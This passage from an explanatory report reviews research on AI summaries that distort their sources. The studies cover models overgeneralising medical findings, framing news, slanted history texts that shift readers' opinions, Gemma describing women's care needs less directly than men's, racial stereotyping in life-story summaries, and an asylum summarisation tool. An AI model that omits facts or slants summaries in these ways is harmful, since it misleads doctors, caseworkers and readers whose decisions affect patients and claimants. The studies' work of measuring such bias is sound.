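Peters and Chin-Yee suggest several explanations but did not test any of them directly. Asking for accuracy may backfire because mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, just as trying not to think of a pink elephant brings one to mind. Newer models may do worse because further training can disrupt skills a model had already learned, and because human raters may reward confident, widely applicable answers over careful ones. The models may also have learned to overgeneralise from scientists, who often do it in their own papers.

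To support the explanation about raters, they point out that ChatGPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released only as a research preview, overgeneralised less than most of the other new models. This is weak evidence, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was a finished product and overgeneralised at almost the same rate.

The later experiment by Peters and colleagues examined one possible cause, that models treat generic wording as stronger evidence. On the five-point scale, ChatGPT-5 rated generic conclusions 1.05 points more credible than laypeople did, and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them 0.69 points more credible. Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated them about 0.2 points lower than laypeople did. When asked how to report a statistically significant result with a medium effect, 6% of people chose the plain generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", while 64% preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective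 treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52% of the time, often on the grounds that hedging makes a message harder for non-experts to interpret.

This fits a preference for broad claims, at least in ChatGPT-5. But DeepSeek-V3.1, like people, mostly chose "this study suggests", even though an earlier DeepSeek model had been one of the worst at keeping conclusions narrow when asked for accuracy. The wording a model recommends may therefore be a poor predictor of how it summarises.

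### Whether the finding still holds

One objection is that summaries are supposed to broaden findings somewhat. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch argues that abstracts are unusually cautious and that readers expect a summary to explain what a result means. Scientists routinely go much further in the discussion sections of their papers than the AI summaries did. He thinks the study measures how closely summaries follow the wording of abstracts and can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

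He is right about the measure, since a change of tense is enough to count. But the argument is less convincing as a defence of the models, because in most of these tests they were given only the abstract, with no discussion section or other evidence that a result held more widely. Whatever the proper style for a summary, a doctor deciding whether to prescribe dulaglutide also needs to know that the trial lasted 26 weeks.

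Grawitch also used the study's three prompts to have newer models, ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarize Peters and Chin-Yee's paper. The summaries did not reliably broaden the paper's claims in the same ways. He calls the test anecdotal, and a single article about chatbots can't show how often summaries of medical research broaden findings.

The 2025 figures should therefore be applied only to models released up to early 2025, since those of late 2026 may be better or worse. An organisation that depends on such summaries could repeat the test on its own model with a hundred abstracts and two people to label them. Ideally, it would count omitted doses, durations and patient groups separately from changes of tense.

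### What readers prefer

Readers' preferences are a poor substitute for such a test. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three abstracts of the same paper: the human-written original, a version edited by Llama 3.1 8B, and one the model wrote from the full text. Readers chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27 to 28%.

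Most of that preference came from readers who knew how each abstract had been written. They chose the edited version 55% of the time. Readers who did not know showed no significant preference, and they guessed the origin correctly in 35 of 98 cases, about what chance would give. The 45% may therefore be due more to the idea of a human author with an AI editor than to the text itself.

Even a preference based on the text would not show that the text was faithful, because the readers had the title and the abstracts but not the paper. They rated qualities such as clarity, length and trustworthiness, and leaving out a dose or a patient group would raise a sentence's clarity score by making it shorter and easier to follow. The readers did notice some gaps, and their most frequent comments on the edited abstracts were about thin evidence, such as a claimed improvement with no numbers behind it.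 Such a claim seems incomplete without a number, but "dulaglutide is effective" reads as a complete sentence even with the 26 weeks left out.

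## News and history: selected facts and shifted opinions

Framing is harder to measure in news than in product reviews or medical abstracts, because a news story has no star rating or dosage to check a summary against. Pastorino and Moosavi built a benchmark of news framing, FIFO, from 15,499 summaries of BBC articles by 27 summarisation models. They found that the more capable models often framed the news more than people did when summarising the same articles.

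### How often models frame the news

A summary counted as framed if it presented the article through a recognisable interpretation, by using loaded wording, assigning blame or a cause, or choosing facts that favour one reading. A summary that only reported the main event counted as not framed. The label is yes or no, so the count doesn't measure how strongly a summary is framed. The label also describes the summary alone, whereas the framing-change rate used for product reviews compares each summary with its source. A faithful summary of a BBC article that was already framed could therefore count as framed.

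A jury of three OpenAI models (GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) labelled every summary by majority vote. An expert in linguistics and framing analysis then labelled 320 of the summaries, settling doubtful cases with a second expert. The jury and the experts agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.616, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually call that substantial, but it leaves many errors. The experts confirmed 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had labelled "not framed".

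Pastorino and Moosavi used these two percentages to correct the jury's counts. If the jury labels a share $p$ of a model's summaries as framed, the calibrated rate is:

$$\text{framing rate} = 0.778\,p + 0.163\,(1 - p)$$

A model with 60% of its summaries labelled as framed would therefore get a rate of 53%. The formula maps every rate to between 16.3% and 77.8%, so the gaps between models are smaller than in the raw counts. It also assumes that the jury's error rates are the same for all summaries. The experts labelled only summaries by models, so the jury may be more or less reliable on summaries by people. If the jury detects framing more readily in a chatbot's prose than in a person's, part of the gap between models and people comes from that difference in detection.

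Among the human-written summaries, the rate was highest for political news, at about 53%, and lowest for health and science, at 31%. Nearly all the more capable models, a group that includes GPT-4, Claude and Llama, exceeded the human rate for politics. Many also exceeded the human rate for health and science, where models tend to broaden the conclusions of medical abstracts. Small, older models such as BART mostly stayed below the human rates, though often because their summaries were too poor to convey an interpretation.

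Size alone doesn't explain the difference, though larger models within a family framed slightly less. Models trained on human-written summaries of BBC articles had framing rates 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same models without that training, so a model can apparently learn a plainer style from examples.

Length may also contribute to the gap, because a longer text has more room for a loaded phrase. The texts labelled as framed averaged 147 words and the others 83, while the human-written summaries are a single sentence each. But the correlation between length and framing was weak (0.19), so length probably accounts for only some of the gap. The newest models in the benchmark are from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation, and their rates may not apply to the models of 2026.

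### Two little-known events, four accounts

FIFO counts frames but does not measure their effect on readers. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 1,912 people chosen to resemble the US population. Each person read about the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, in which about 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students campaigned for university courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

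After each text, participants gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal) and averaged them across the two events.

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, describes how the team made the four versions. One was the Wikipedia article, lightly edited to match the length of the AI texts. GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers gave it the role of a historian and teacher and a straightforward request. For the slanted versions, they first gave it a list of survey questions on political issues with consistently liberal or consistently conservative answers.

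The slanted texts were still factually accurate. Like the two payroll summaries, these invented sentences are both true but select different facts:

> In February 1919, 65,000 Seattle workers from many trades stopped work together in the country's first general strike.

> In February 1919, a general strike disrupted Seattle for several days and ended without success.

The first selects the number of workers and their solidarity, the second the disruption and the outcome.

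The results were as follows:

| Version | Average opinion (1 to 5) | Difference from Wikipedia | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

Cohen's d is the difference divided by the spread of opinions (the standard deviation). If opinions follow a bell curve, a d of 0.14 means a random reader of the default summaries would be more liberal than a random reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the text made no difference. For the liberal summaries, the figure is about 58%.

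Shu and colleagues describe the default effect as a shift from a moderate stance towards a somewhat liberal one, which makes it sound larger than it was, because both averages lie about halfway between 3 (moderate) and 4 (somewhat liberal). The finding is also less secure than the one for the liberal summaries. When liberals, moderates and conservatives were analysed separately, the default summaries had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect. The liberal summaries, by contrast, moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The conservative summaries significantly moved only conservatives, by 0.17 points.

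The comparison with Wikipedia also lacks a neutral baseline. It can show that GPT-4o's default account is more liberal than Wikipedia's, but Karell and colleagues reject the idea that Wikipedia, or any source, is unbiased. The AI texts had shorter sentences and were easier to read, which may have made them more persuasive whatever their slant. Comparing the two slanted versions avoids both problems, since the same model wrote both. Their readers ended up 0.31 points apart, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

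People still learned the facts from slanted summaries. On multiple-choice questions whose answers were in all four texts, readers of the AI summaries did better than readers of Wikipedia. This was true even when the summary was slanted, and whether or not it was labelled as AI-written. If an organisation quizzed its reviewers on the facts of a case, they could therefore get excellent scores even though a summary had shifted their opinions.

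### Search summaries with both sides on the page

Participants in the history experiment read only one account of each event, but *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested people who had evidence for both sides in front of them. In April 2025, the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, fluoride in drinking water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve short results: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. GPT-4o wrote 100-word summaries from these results alone, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Four fifths of the participants saw one of these summaries, at the top or in the middle of the page.

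The raw-milk page shows how the selection worked. One result reported evidence from large studies in several countries that raw farm milk protects children against asthma and allergies. The benefit summary reported this fairly, saying the milk "may reduce the risk". It also praised raw milk for keeping "its full nutritional profile" without pasteurisation. The summary omitted all four results on harms, so someone who read only the summary would not learn that dairies pasteurise milk to kill dangerous bacteria. Some pages also contained false statements, which the researchers pointed out to participants afterwards.

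On a six-point scale, people who saw a benefit summary rated the product or practice 0.38 points more favourably than people who saw the same results without a summary. A harm summary lowered the rating by 0.40 points. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only about three quarters of those shown a summary rated its usefulness, a question for people who remembered reading it, so the effect on actual readers was probably somewhat larger. Everything in the summaries also appeared elsewhere on the page, and people who saw one did not spend more time reading, so the most likely explanations are emphasis and repetition.

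The effects on other outcomes were smaller. Harm summaries lowered people's intention to use the product by 0.35 points and shifted their views on policy by 0.34 points in the same direction, while benefit summaries had no significant effect on either. The difference between the two kinds of summary was not itself significant, so these results don't establish that only harm summaries persuade. Moving the summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, mainly for harm summaries, but had no detectable effect on intentions or views on policy.

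Benefit summaries had a larger effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic. Knowing more about the topic did not reduce the effect of harm summaries. People who trusted AI more also shifted more on most measures.

### Rewritten news that readers rated the same

In *When AI Rewrites the News*, Khatiwada, Pappu and colleagues (2026) give the details behind the stable perceptions that their University of Delaware research group, Sensify Lab, reported. They recruited 180 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person read one of four AI rewrites of a real news article about local emergency managers who no longer counted on help from FEMA, the US disaster agency. The rewrites had either a neutral or a highly emotional tone and either a balanced or a one-sided selection of views. Another 45 people read the original.

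On a seven-point scale, readers rated the original 5.38 for trustworthiness and the rewrites between 5.20 and 5.44. Ratings of bias and of imbalance in the arguments were similarly close, and none of the rewrites differed significantly from the original. But readers' disgust rose from 2.62 to 3.36 on a five-point scale in both emotional versions, and their anxiety rose from 2.84 to 3.53 in the emotional, one-sided one.

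Participants rated the article but did not give their opinions on FEMA or disaster relief, so the experiment does not show whether the rewrites changed those opinions. It does suggest that readers can miss a one-sided selection. The neutral, one-sided version omitted opposing views but scored 5.02 for bias, almost the same as the original's 5.00.

The stable ratings may partly reflect careless answers. Participants tended to rate the same article as both trustworthy and biased, and Khatiwada and colleagues discarded 115 of 225 sets of written comments as copied, off-topic, AI-generated or otherwise unusable. With 45 people in each group, the experiment could also miss effects as small as those in the history experiment.

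After the first ratings, the 180 readers learned that an LLM had modified their article, saw the original and rated the article again. Average trust fell by about 0.26 points, while ratings of bias did not change reliably. Trust rose only for the neutral, balanced version, from 5.27 to 5.49, and fell most for the emotional, one-sided version, from 5.42 to 4.87. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports a modest improvement in trust.

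The overall fall was only just significant (p = 0.042), and an analysis of all the ratings together found no reliable effect of disclosure. Readers received the disclosure and the original article at the same time, so either could have caused the fall. Seeing the original did not make the omissions obvious. When asked how far the AI had changed the article's meaning or tone, readers gave the neutral, one-sided version the lowest score of the four, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

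### From paid volunteers to professional reviewers

None of these experiments tested people who judge cases for a living. Daniel Karell, one of the researchers behind the history experiment, said in an interview for *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) that the team had chosen events few people know about. He thought summaries of the September 11 attacks would probably have had no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them.

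Professionals also have firm opinions about their field, but a new patient or applicant is as unfamiliar to them as the Seattle strike was to most participants. Their expertise should help, because they know what a file normally contains. A pharmacist who sees no mention of allergies may look for one. Expertise offers less protection when the missing fact is specific to the case, like the deleted pay-rate file in the payroll example, because nothing would prompt the reviewer to look for it. Prior opinions can also make a slant more effective, as when the conservative summaries mainly shifted the opinions of conservatives. A caseworker who already doubts an applicant may readily accept a summary that emphasises inconsistencies.

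Higher stakes probably reduce the effect too. Xu and colleagues paid participants one dollar for a task that typically took under five minutes, and nothing depended on the answers. A reviewer who would be responsible for a wrong decision has more reason to read closely, though reading the summary closely helps more against loaded wording than against omissions.

Access to the source should help people who use it. But in the search experiment, the summary shifted people's attitudes even though all twelve results were on the page, which suggests that having the source nearby is not enough. Participants saw only snippets and could not click through to full articles, which might have changed some minds. However, reading a long case file takes far more effort than glancing down a page of search results.

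Professionals' task probably makes them more vulnerable than the participants in the history experiment. Those participants read about a strike in 1919 and then gave their opinion of strikes in general, which they had been forming all their lives. A reviewer judges the same case that the summary describes, often with little other information about it, so the effect could be larger. Even a small effect would matter in close decisions. If a summary made reviewers more favourable by 0.14 standard deviations, the size of the default summaries' effect, reviewers who had approved 50 of every 100 cases would approve about 56. Those who had approved 95 would approve only one or two more.

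## Care records and life stories: differences visible only in comparison

A social worker who reads an AI summary of a woman's care record cannot tell how the same model would have summarised the same record about a man. To find out, someone has to change the gender in the record and have the model summarise both versions. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) did this with 617 descriptions of older people from a London council. Google's Gemma described women's needs less directly than men's and mentioned women's health problems slightly less often. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure in the study.

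More than half of England's local authorities use LLMs to support social workers, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Large language models used by councils in England to support social workers*. LSE, Rickman's university, notes in *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that it is unclear which models they use. The results may therefore not describe the summaries that councils read today.

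### How the paired test works

A *paired test* gives a model two versions of a source that differ in one attribute, such as gender, and compares the summaries over many pairs. Both versions describe the same needs, so a consistent difference between the summaries points to the model's handling of gender. Rickman proceeded as follows:

1. Choose records in which a change of gender leaves everything else plausible. The council's files covered 3,046 older people and dated from 2010 to 2020. Each included a passage in which a social worker described the person's needs. Rickman kept passages of 200 to 500 words and dropped duplicates and any that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific conditions, such as a past mastectomy.
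2. Write the second version. Llama 3 copied out each passage, correcting the spelling and punctuation, and then rewrote the copy with the gender changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". Rickman discarded pairs whose sentences no longer matched in number and length, which left 361 pairs originally about women and 256 originally about men.
3. Summarise both versions under the same conditions. Gemma and Llama 3, both from 2024, did this alongside two models from 2019, Google's T5 and Meta's BART. Each model summarised every version six times with different length limits, for a total of 29,616 summaries. (The university's press release gives this number as pairs, which doubles it.)
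4. Try the measuring tools on the sources. One of three programs for scoring how positive a text is gave different scores to the male and female versions of the same passage. It would have reported a gender difference even in perfect summaries, so Rickman did not use it.
5. Compare the summaries by how positive they are, how often they use words from certain themes, and how often they use each individual word.
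6. Check whether the model invented facts in one version or omitted them from the other. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which a model had added a diagnosis. When a man's summary named an illness and the woman's did not, the model had therefore almost always left it out of hers.

Rickman analysed the positivity scores with a mixed-effects regression, which accounts for many of the summaries describing the same person. Rickman then used chi-squared tests to compare the number of words from each theme in men's and women's summaries. A difference in how often a single word appeared counted only if it was significant both in a test of the total counts and in a regression that compared counts within each record. Because the study tested thousands of words, some would differ by chance, so Rickman adjusted the tests of total counts to limit false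 positives.

The design also suits other kinds of text. *HALF* (2025), a collection of fairness tests for LLMs, includes 683 pairs of news articles that differ only in whether the main character is a man or a woman.

### What Gemma wrote differently

Gemma wrote 3,702 summaries for each gender. The table shows how often some words and themes appeared in them:

| Word or theme | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
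| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| "describe" | 3,295 | 1,764 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Physical appearance terms | 1,832 | 2,014 |

In one pair, the man's summary stated that he "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's summary read, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another, the man's summary listed the delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 he had been treated for in hospital, while the woman's mentioned only complications.

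The largest difference was that Gemma more often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes Mrs Smith's care needs") and a man's by describing the man. Opening with the document takes up space without giving any information, and under a tight length limit this probably accounts for some of the missing health terms.

Gemma's summaries more often described outright what a man could or couldn't do, rather than simply presenting men as less capable. The word "able" was also more frequent in men's summaries (848 against 689), and "needs" was more frequent in women's (3,656 against 3,209). Gemma used subjective words such as "dirty" or "rude" almost equally often for men and women.

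Both of the remaining tools scored Gemma's summaries of women as more positive than its summaries of men. The gaps were small (0.007 and 0.042 on scales from 0 to 1) and the two tools' scores barely correlated (0.09), so the word counts are better evidence. A positive summary may also disadvantage the person it describes, because councils allocate care by need and a woman who sounds as if she is managing well may get less of it.

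BART and T5 differed more in the facts they selected. BART included in one woman's summary that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", but left this out of the man's. It used "unwise" 12 times for women and 5 times for men. These counts are too small for a significant result, but Rickman points out that even one such sentence could influence the professional who reads it.

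Llama 3 used nearly equal numbers of physical health terms for women (13,696) and men (13,618). It may have had an advantage because it had also prepared the texts, though its copies were almost exact. The measures could also have missed subtler differences in framing, and Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised material from Wikipedia.

### Separating gender from chance

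Models can change their answers when a question is reworded, even if the rewording should make no difference. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient. Changing the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the answers, and paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1%. Someone who saw only the first figure would mistake much of the model's general instability for an effect of gender.

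Yang and colleagues therefore argue that a paired test needs a baseline, such as paraphrases that change about as much of the text as the gender swap does. When they repeated a published test of two Llama models' treatment recommendations with such a baseline, they found no significant effect of gender. Only 5 of their 120 comparisons were significant, and all 5 involved adding expressive words such as "really" to the patient's description. The datasets were small and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, so they could have missed a real effect.

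The same caution applies to tests of clinical decisions. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of emergency triage decisions by five commercial models. Without a baseline, it is hard to say how many of those changes were due to gender.

Ordinary instability is unlikely to explain Gemma's results, although Rickman did not use paraphrases as a baseline. Instability should produce differences in both directions, which would largely cancel out over 617 pairs, but Gemma used "text" almost twice as often for women. The rewriting could also have affected the summaries, but Llama 3 had rewritten the male version in some pairs and the female version in others, so most of that effect would cancel out too. Llama 3's own summaries of the same pairs are a useful check, because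 they showed no consistent difference. Gemma's pattern also reappeared when Rickman repeated the test on about 400 artificial care records.

The evidence is weaker for the themes than for the most common words. As in the shopping experiment, the chi-squared test overstates the certainty, here because terms cluster within a record and each record contributed six summaries of each version.

Checking whether changes favor one direction can reveal a bias that counting changed answers would almost miss. Yang and colleagues had the model Qwen3-32B decide whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing a man's biography into a woman's cut the odds of "professor" by about 40%. But the gender swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, because the model was usually too sure of its answer for this shift to change it. The number of pairs a test needs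 depends on how large the bias is relative to random variation.

### What a social worker sees

Suppose a social worker reads a summary by Gemma saying that Mrs Smith has a medical history of type 2 diabetes, dementia and hypothyroidism. When the same record was about a man, Gemma listed the same three conditions but called the history "complex". The social worker would find nothing wrong by checking the summary against Mrs Smith's record, because all three conditions are there and there is no rule about when a summary should call them complex.

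Checking the record would help more where Gemma had left out an illness, because the social worker could notice the omission and correct it. But they would have no reason to connect it with the person's gender. Comparing summaries from the same caseload wouldn't reveal the connection either, because the clients have different illnesses and circumstances, and any difference in wording would seem to reflect those.

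The differences are also too small to stand out. Gemma's summaries averaged about 3.9 physical health terms for women and 4.1 for men, or roughly one extra term for men in every five or six summaries. "Unable" appeared about 7 times per hundred summaries of women and 10 per hundred of men.

A summary could still affect an assessment of need. A manager deciding whom to visit first might put a woman described as independent further down the list. A social worker who read the same description might arrive expecting to arrange less help, and might ask fewer questions about washing or falls. Rickman expects an in-person visit to correct some of these impressions but doubts it would correct them all.

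The study shows that one model described identical needs differently. It did not measure any effect on real decisions, since no social worker assessed a case from the summaries and nobody tracked what care the people received. Any claim that these differences lead to unequal care is therefore an inference.

Research on other records makes that inference plausible, though the wording in those records is harsher than anything typical of Gemma. *Detecting stigmatizing language in clinical notes with large language models* cites evidence that the term "substance abuser" leads to more negative attitudes among clinicians than "substance use disorder" and makes appropriate treatment less likely. *Identifying and Reducing Stigmatizing Language in Home Health Care* reports that American home care visits averaged 46 minutes for patients whose notes contained stigmatising language and 70 minutes for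 other patients. The notes did not necessarily cause the shorter visits, because a nurse who dislikes a patient may both write harshly and leave early.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) extends the paired test to decisions. The researchers had models summarise texts that differed only in the person's demographic details, removed the demographic words from the summaries, and asked a model to make a decision from what was left. If the decisions still differ between groups, the cause must be which facts the summaries include and how they word them. Repeating this with social workers instead of a model making the decisions would test the inference about care directly.

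### Life stories

Swapping the gender works for a short description of someone's mobility and medication, but less well for a life story, because changing a few words cannot turn a Black woman's account of her life into one that a white man might have given. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (Subbiah, Mian and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each summary with the person's own words and tests whether the changes differ by race and gender.

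The life stories came from 154 interviews in a long-running American study of adulthood, in which people described their lives as if they were the chapters of a book. The interviews averaged about 3,500 words, including the interviewer's questions. Of the participants, 64% were women and 36% men; 57% were white and 43% Black. Three small open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, each wrote five summaries per interview. The prompt asked how the person finds meaning in life and what their core values are.

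To measure changes in emotional and psychological language, Subbiah and colleagues scored each interview and its summaries with the same tools, most of which look words up in a list. For each interview they calculated

$$\text{shift} = \frac{2(\mu - f)}{|\mu| + |f|}$$

where $f$ is the interview's score and $\mu$ is the average score of its summaries. If 4% of the words in an interview concern family, compared with an average of 6% in the summaries, the shift is 0.4. The researchers then averaged the shifts for Black women, Black men, white women and white men.

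White men's stories became more positive in the summaries than some other groups' stories, and had the largest relative increases in language suggesting competence. Language suggesting warmth increased most for Black men. The summaries also emphasised leisure more for white women than for Black women. Overlap in wording with the interviews was similar for all groups, but how closely the meaning matched sometimes differed. For example, Qwen's summaries were furthest in meaning from the interviews for Black men, and Llama-3.2-3B's were closer for white men than for Black men or women.

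These comparisons are weaker evidence than a paired test because the groups told different stories. A model may make one story more cheerful than another because of what happened in it, whatever the speaker's race or gender. The researchers also made many comparisons and don't mention adjusting for this when they describe their statistics. They call many of the shifts small and think some of the models may still be good enough to use.

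For core values, they did run a paired test, in which each model summarised the same interview with and without a sentence stating the person's race and gender. With that sentence, all three models listed values such as self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. Llama-3.1-8B listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women. Because the interview was the same, the added sentence must have caused any difference beyond random variation between summaries. Interviewers' notes and forms often state race and gender, so a model may well receive these details without anyone intending it to use them.

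### Comparison with psychologists' readings

Three psychology students who worked with these interviews, one a doctoral student, read eight in full and rated the models' summaries. They found racial stereotypes in 8 to 21% of the summaries about Black people, depending on the model, and in none about white people. More surprisingly, they found gender stereotypes in 25 to 33% of the summaries about men and in 8 to 12% of those about women.

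Subbiah and colleagues take this as support for the automatic measures, which had also found the most harmful changes in stories by Black people and by men. The agreement is only partial, because the automatic measures showed the largest increases in warmth for Black men, while the students thought the two Llama models' summaries were warmer about white people and about women. The two need not agree, since the automatic measures track the change from the interview and the students rated the tone of the summary alone. The ratings cover only two people from each group, so a figure of 8% could come from one of three raters objecting to one summary, and they can't show which measure gives the better picture.

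The students' comments are more informative about omission. The models repeatedly left out or skimmed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently omitted a brother's death, and another woman's summary did not mention the childhood sexual abuse she had discussed at length. The students had wrongly assumed that the summaries covered the whole interview, but the pattern remained after the researchers removed the comments this affected.

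In other examples, models changed the meaning of what participants said. A Black participant described growing up in Black communities with few positive experiences of white people, and a model interpreted this as "hatred for white people". Another participant had done well at school before becoming addicted, but his summary described his entire life as revolving around addiction. Anyone who reads the interviews can see these distortions, unlike the tilt in Gemma's summaries.

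The paper also suggests that larger models may introduce more bias when they interpret a text rather than copy from it. Its evidence is that Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest model tested, produced the fewest stereotypes. Racial stereotypes appeared in 4% of its summaries and gender stereotypes in 17%, compared with 10% and 21 to 23% for the two larger models. However, the ratings cover just eight people, and one of the three models belongs to a different family. All three are also small by current standards, since for privacy reasons the researchers could use only models that ran on their own secure computers. Two other studies found small differences in the opposite direction. In Pastorino and Moosavi's news benchmark, larger models within a family framed articles a little less, and Yang and colleagues found marginally less gender bias in Qwen3-32B than in Qwen3-8B. The suggestion is worth testing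 on larger models, but the interviews can't yet support it.

### Human note-takers

People also write about patients differently depending on who the patient is. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of research on clinicians' notes, cites a study in which physicians' notes about Black patients had up to 50% higher odds of containing stigmatising language or wording that cast doubt on what the patient said. *Stigmatizing and Positive Language in Birth Clinical Notes* also found higher odds of stigmatising language for Black patients. Such language may be uncommon overall. *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* examined 13 million notes from one American health system and found terms that undermined the patient's credibility in 0.82% of them.

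The social workers who wrote the London records may have had similar habits. A paired test excludes those habits from the comparison, because the male and female versions contain the same description. Gemma therefore added the difference in its summaries to whatever bias the records already had. *Response to Sun and Colleagues*, a defence of AI in clinical documentation, argues that several common worries about bias do not apply when a model only summarises clinicians' notes or conversations. Llama 3's results fit that view, but Gemma's show that summarising can itself introduce a difference.

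A council that uses one model for every record applies the same bias to all of them, even if the model is no more biased than the average social worker. Social workers vary, so a client whom one describes vaguely may later meet another who is more precise. However, a council can test a model before buying it by running hundreds of pairs of records that describe the same person, once as a man and once as a woman, and can choose another model if the results are poor. It could hardly ask a social worker to write up the same person twice in this way without the worker noticing.

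No published study appears to have compared AI and human summaries directly on this point. In *Beyond Time Saved*, Ekstrom (2026) examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the note. None systematically compared how well AI and human notes preserved the patient's story, and none reported results by language and demographic group. The six were a selection, so other evaluations may have done so. Subbiah and colleagues print a human-written summary of one life story as an example, but their raters judged only the models' summaries. A direct comparison could use Rickman's method with social workers writing the summaries. Each social worker would see only one version of any record, and the researchers would count the same words that Rickman counted in Gemma's summaries.

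## Asylum interviews and an accident video: summaries of testimony and events

A claim for asylum often depends on whether an official believes one person's account of events in another country. In Britain that official is a caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, who works largely from the transcript of the claimant's interview. A transcript can exceed 50 pages. Since April 2026 a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation (ACS) has also given caseworkers AI summaries of these transcripts.

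According to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), ACS runs on GPT-4o, the OpenAI model that wrote the accounts of the Seattle strike in the history experiment. Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend ACS. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, notes that the Home Office has publicly confirmed only that it uses a large language model.

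### Why one detail can decide a claim

Many asylum seekers have no documents or witnesses to support their account, so caseworkers often judge credibility by consistency. They compare the interview with what the person said on arrival, any written statement, and what is known about the country. A contradiction between two accounts can count heavily against a claimant, so a summary that creates or hides one can affect the decision.

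In an invented case, a man says on arrival that the police arrested him in March. At question 40 of his interview, he says it was April. At question 95, he corrects this to March, explaining that he had converted the date wrongly from his country's calendar. A summary might report that he "stated that the police arrested him in April". He did state that, so the sentence could well pass a faithfulness check. But the caseworker would see a date that conflicts with his account on arrival, without his explanation.

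An omission can also favour the claimant. If the summary gave only the corrected date, the caseworker would not learn that he had changed his answer, which might be worth asking about. Dropping a hedge can also mislead the caseworker. Someone who says "around March, I think" allows that it may have been April, but if the summary reads "in March", a later mention of April looks like a contradiction.

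The legal scholar Johari (2026) objects that ACS reconstructs the claimant's account without showing where its version differs from the transcript. A caseworker who reads only the summary can't tell whether an apparent contradiction comes from the claimant or from the model.

### The pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in 2024 and published the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). It ran the pilot in two eight-week phases, using two decision-making units chosen because they were available. In May and June, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In September and October, 45 used them and 15 did not. The groups with the tool logged 334 cases, and the comparison groups logged 95.

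Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. The caseworkers reported the data themselves. The Home Office also piloted a second tool, Asylum Policy Search, which finds and summarises official information about countries. It reported that the two groups in that pilot had a similar mix of nationalities and claims. It gave no such comparison for ACS, so easier cases could explain some of the time saved.

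The Home Office based its survey results on the 26 caseworkers who replied after the first phase and left out the replies from the second, when only six responded. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using it, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Six of the 26 (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries.

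Later accounts omit some of these details. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing critical of the tool, gives the figure as 23% of caseworkers without mentioning how few answered. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* reported that less than half said the tool gave them the correct information, although the 42% figure concerned the amount of information.

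The designers left references to the transcript out of all the summaries to keep the pilot technically simple. Some caseworkers said that the summaries saved them little time as a result, presumably because they had to search the transcript for anything they wanted to confirm.

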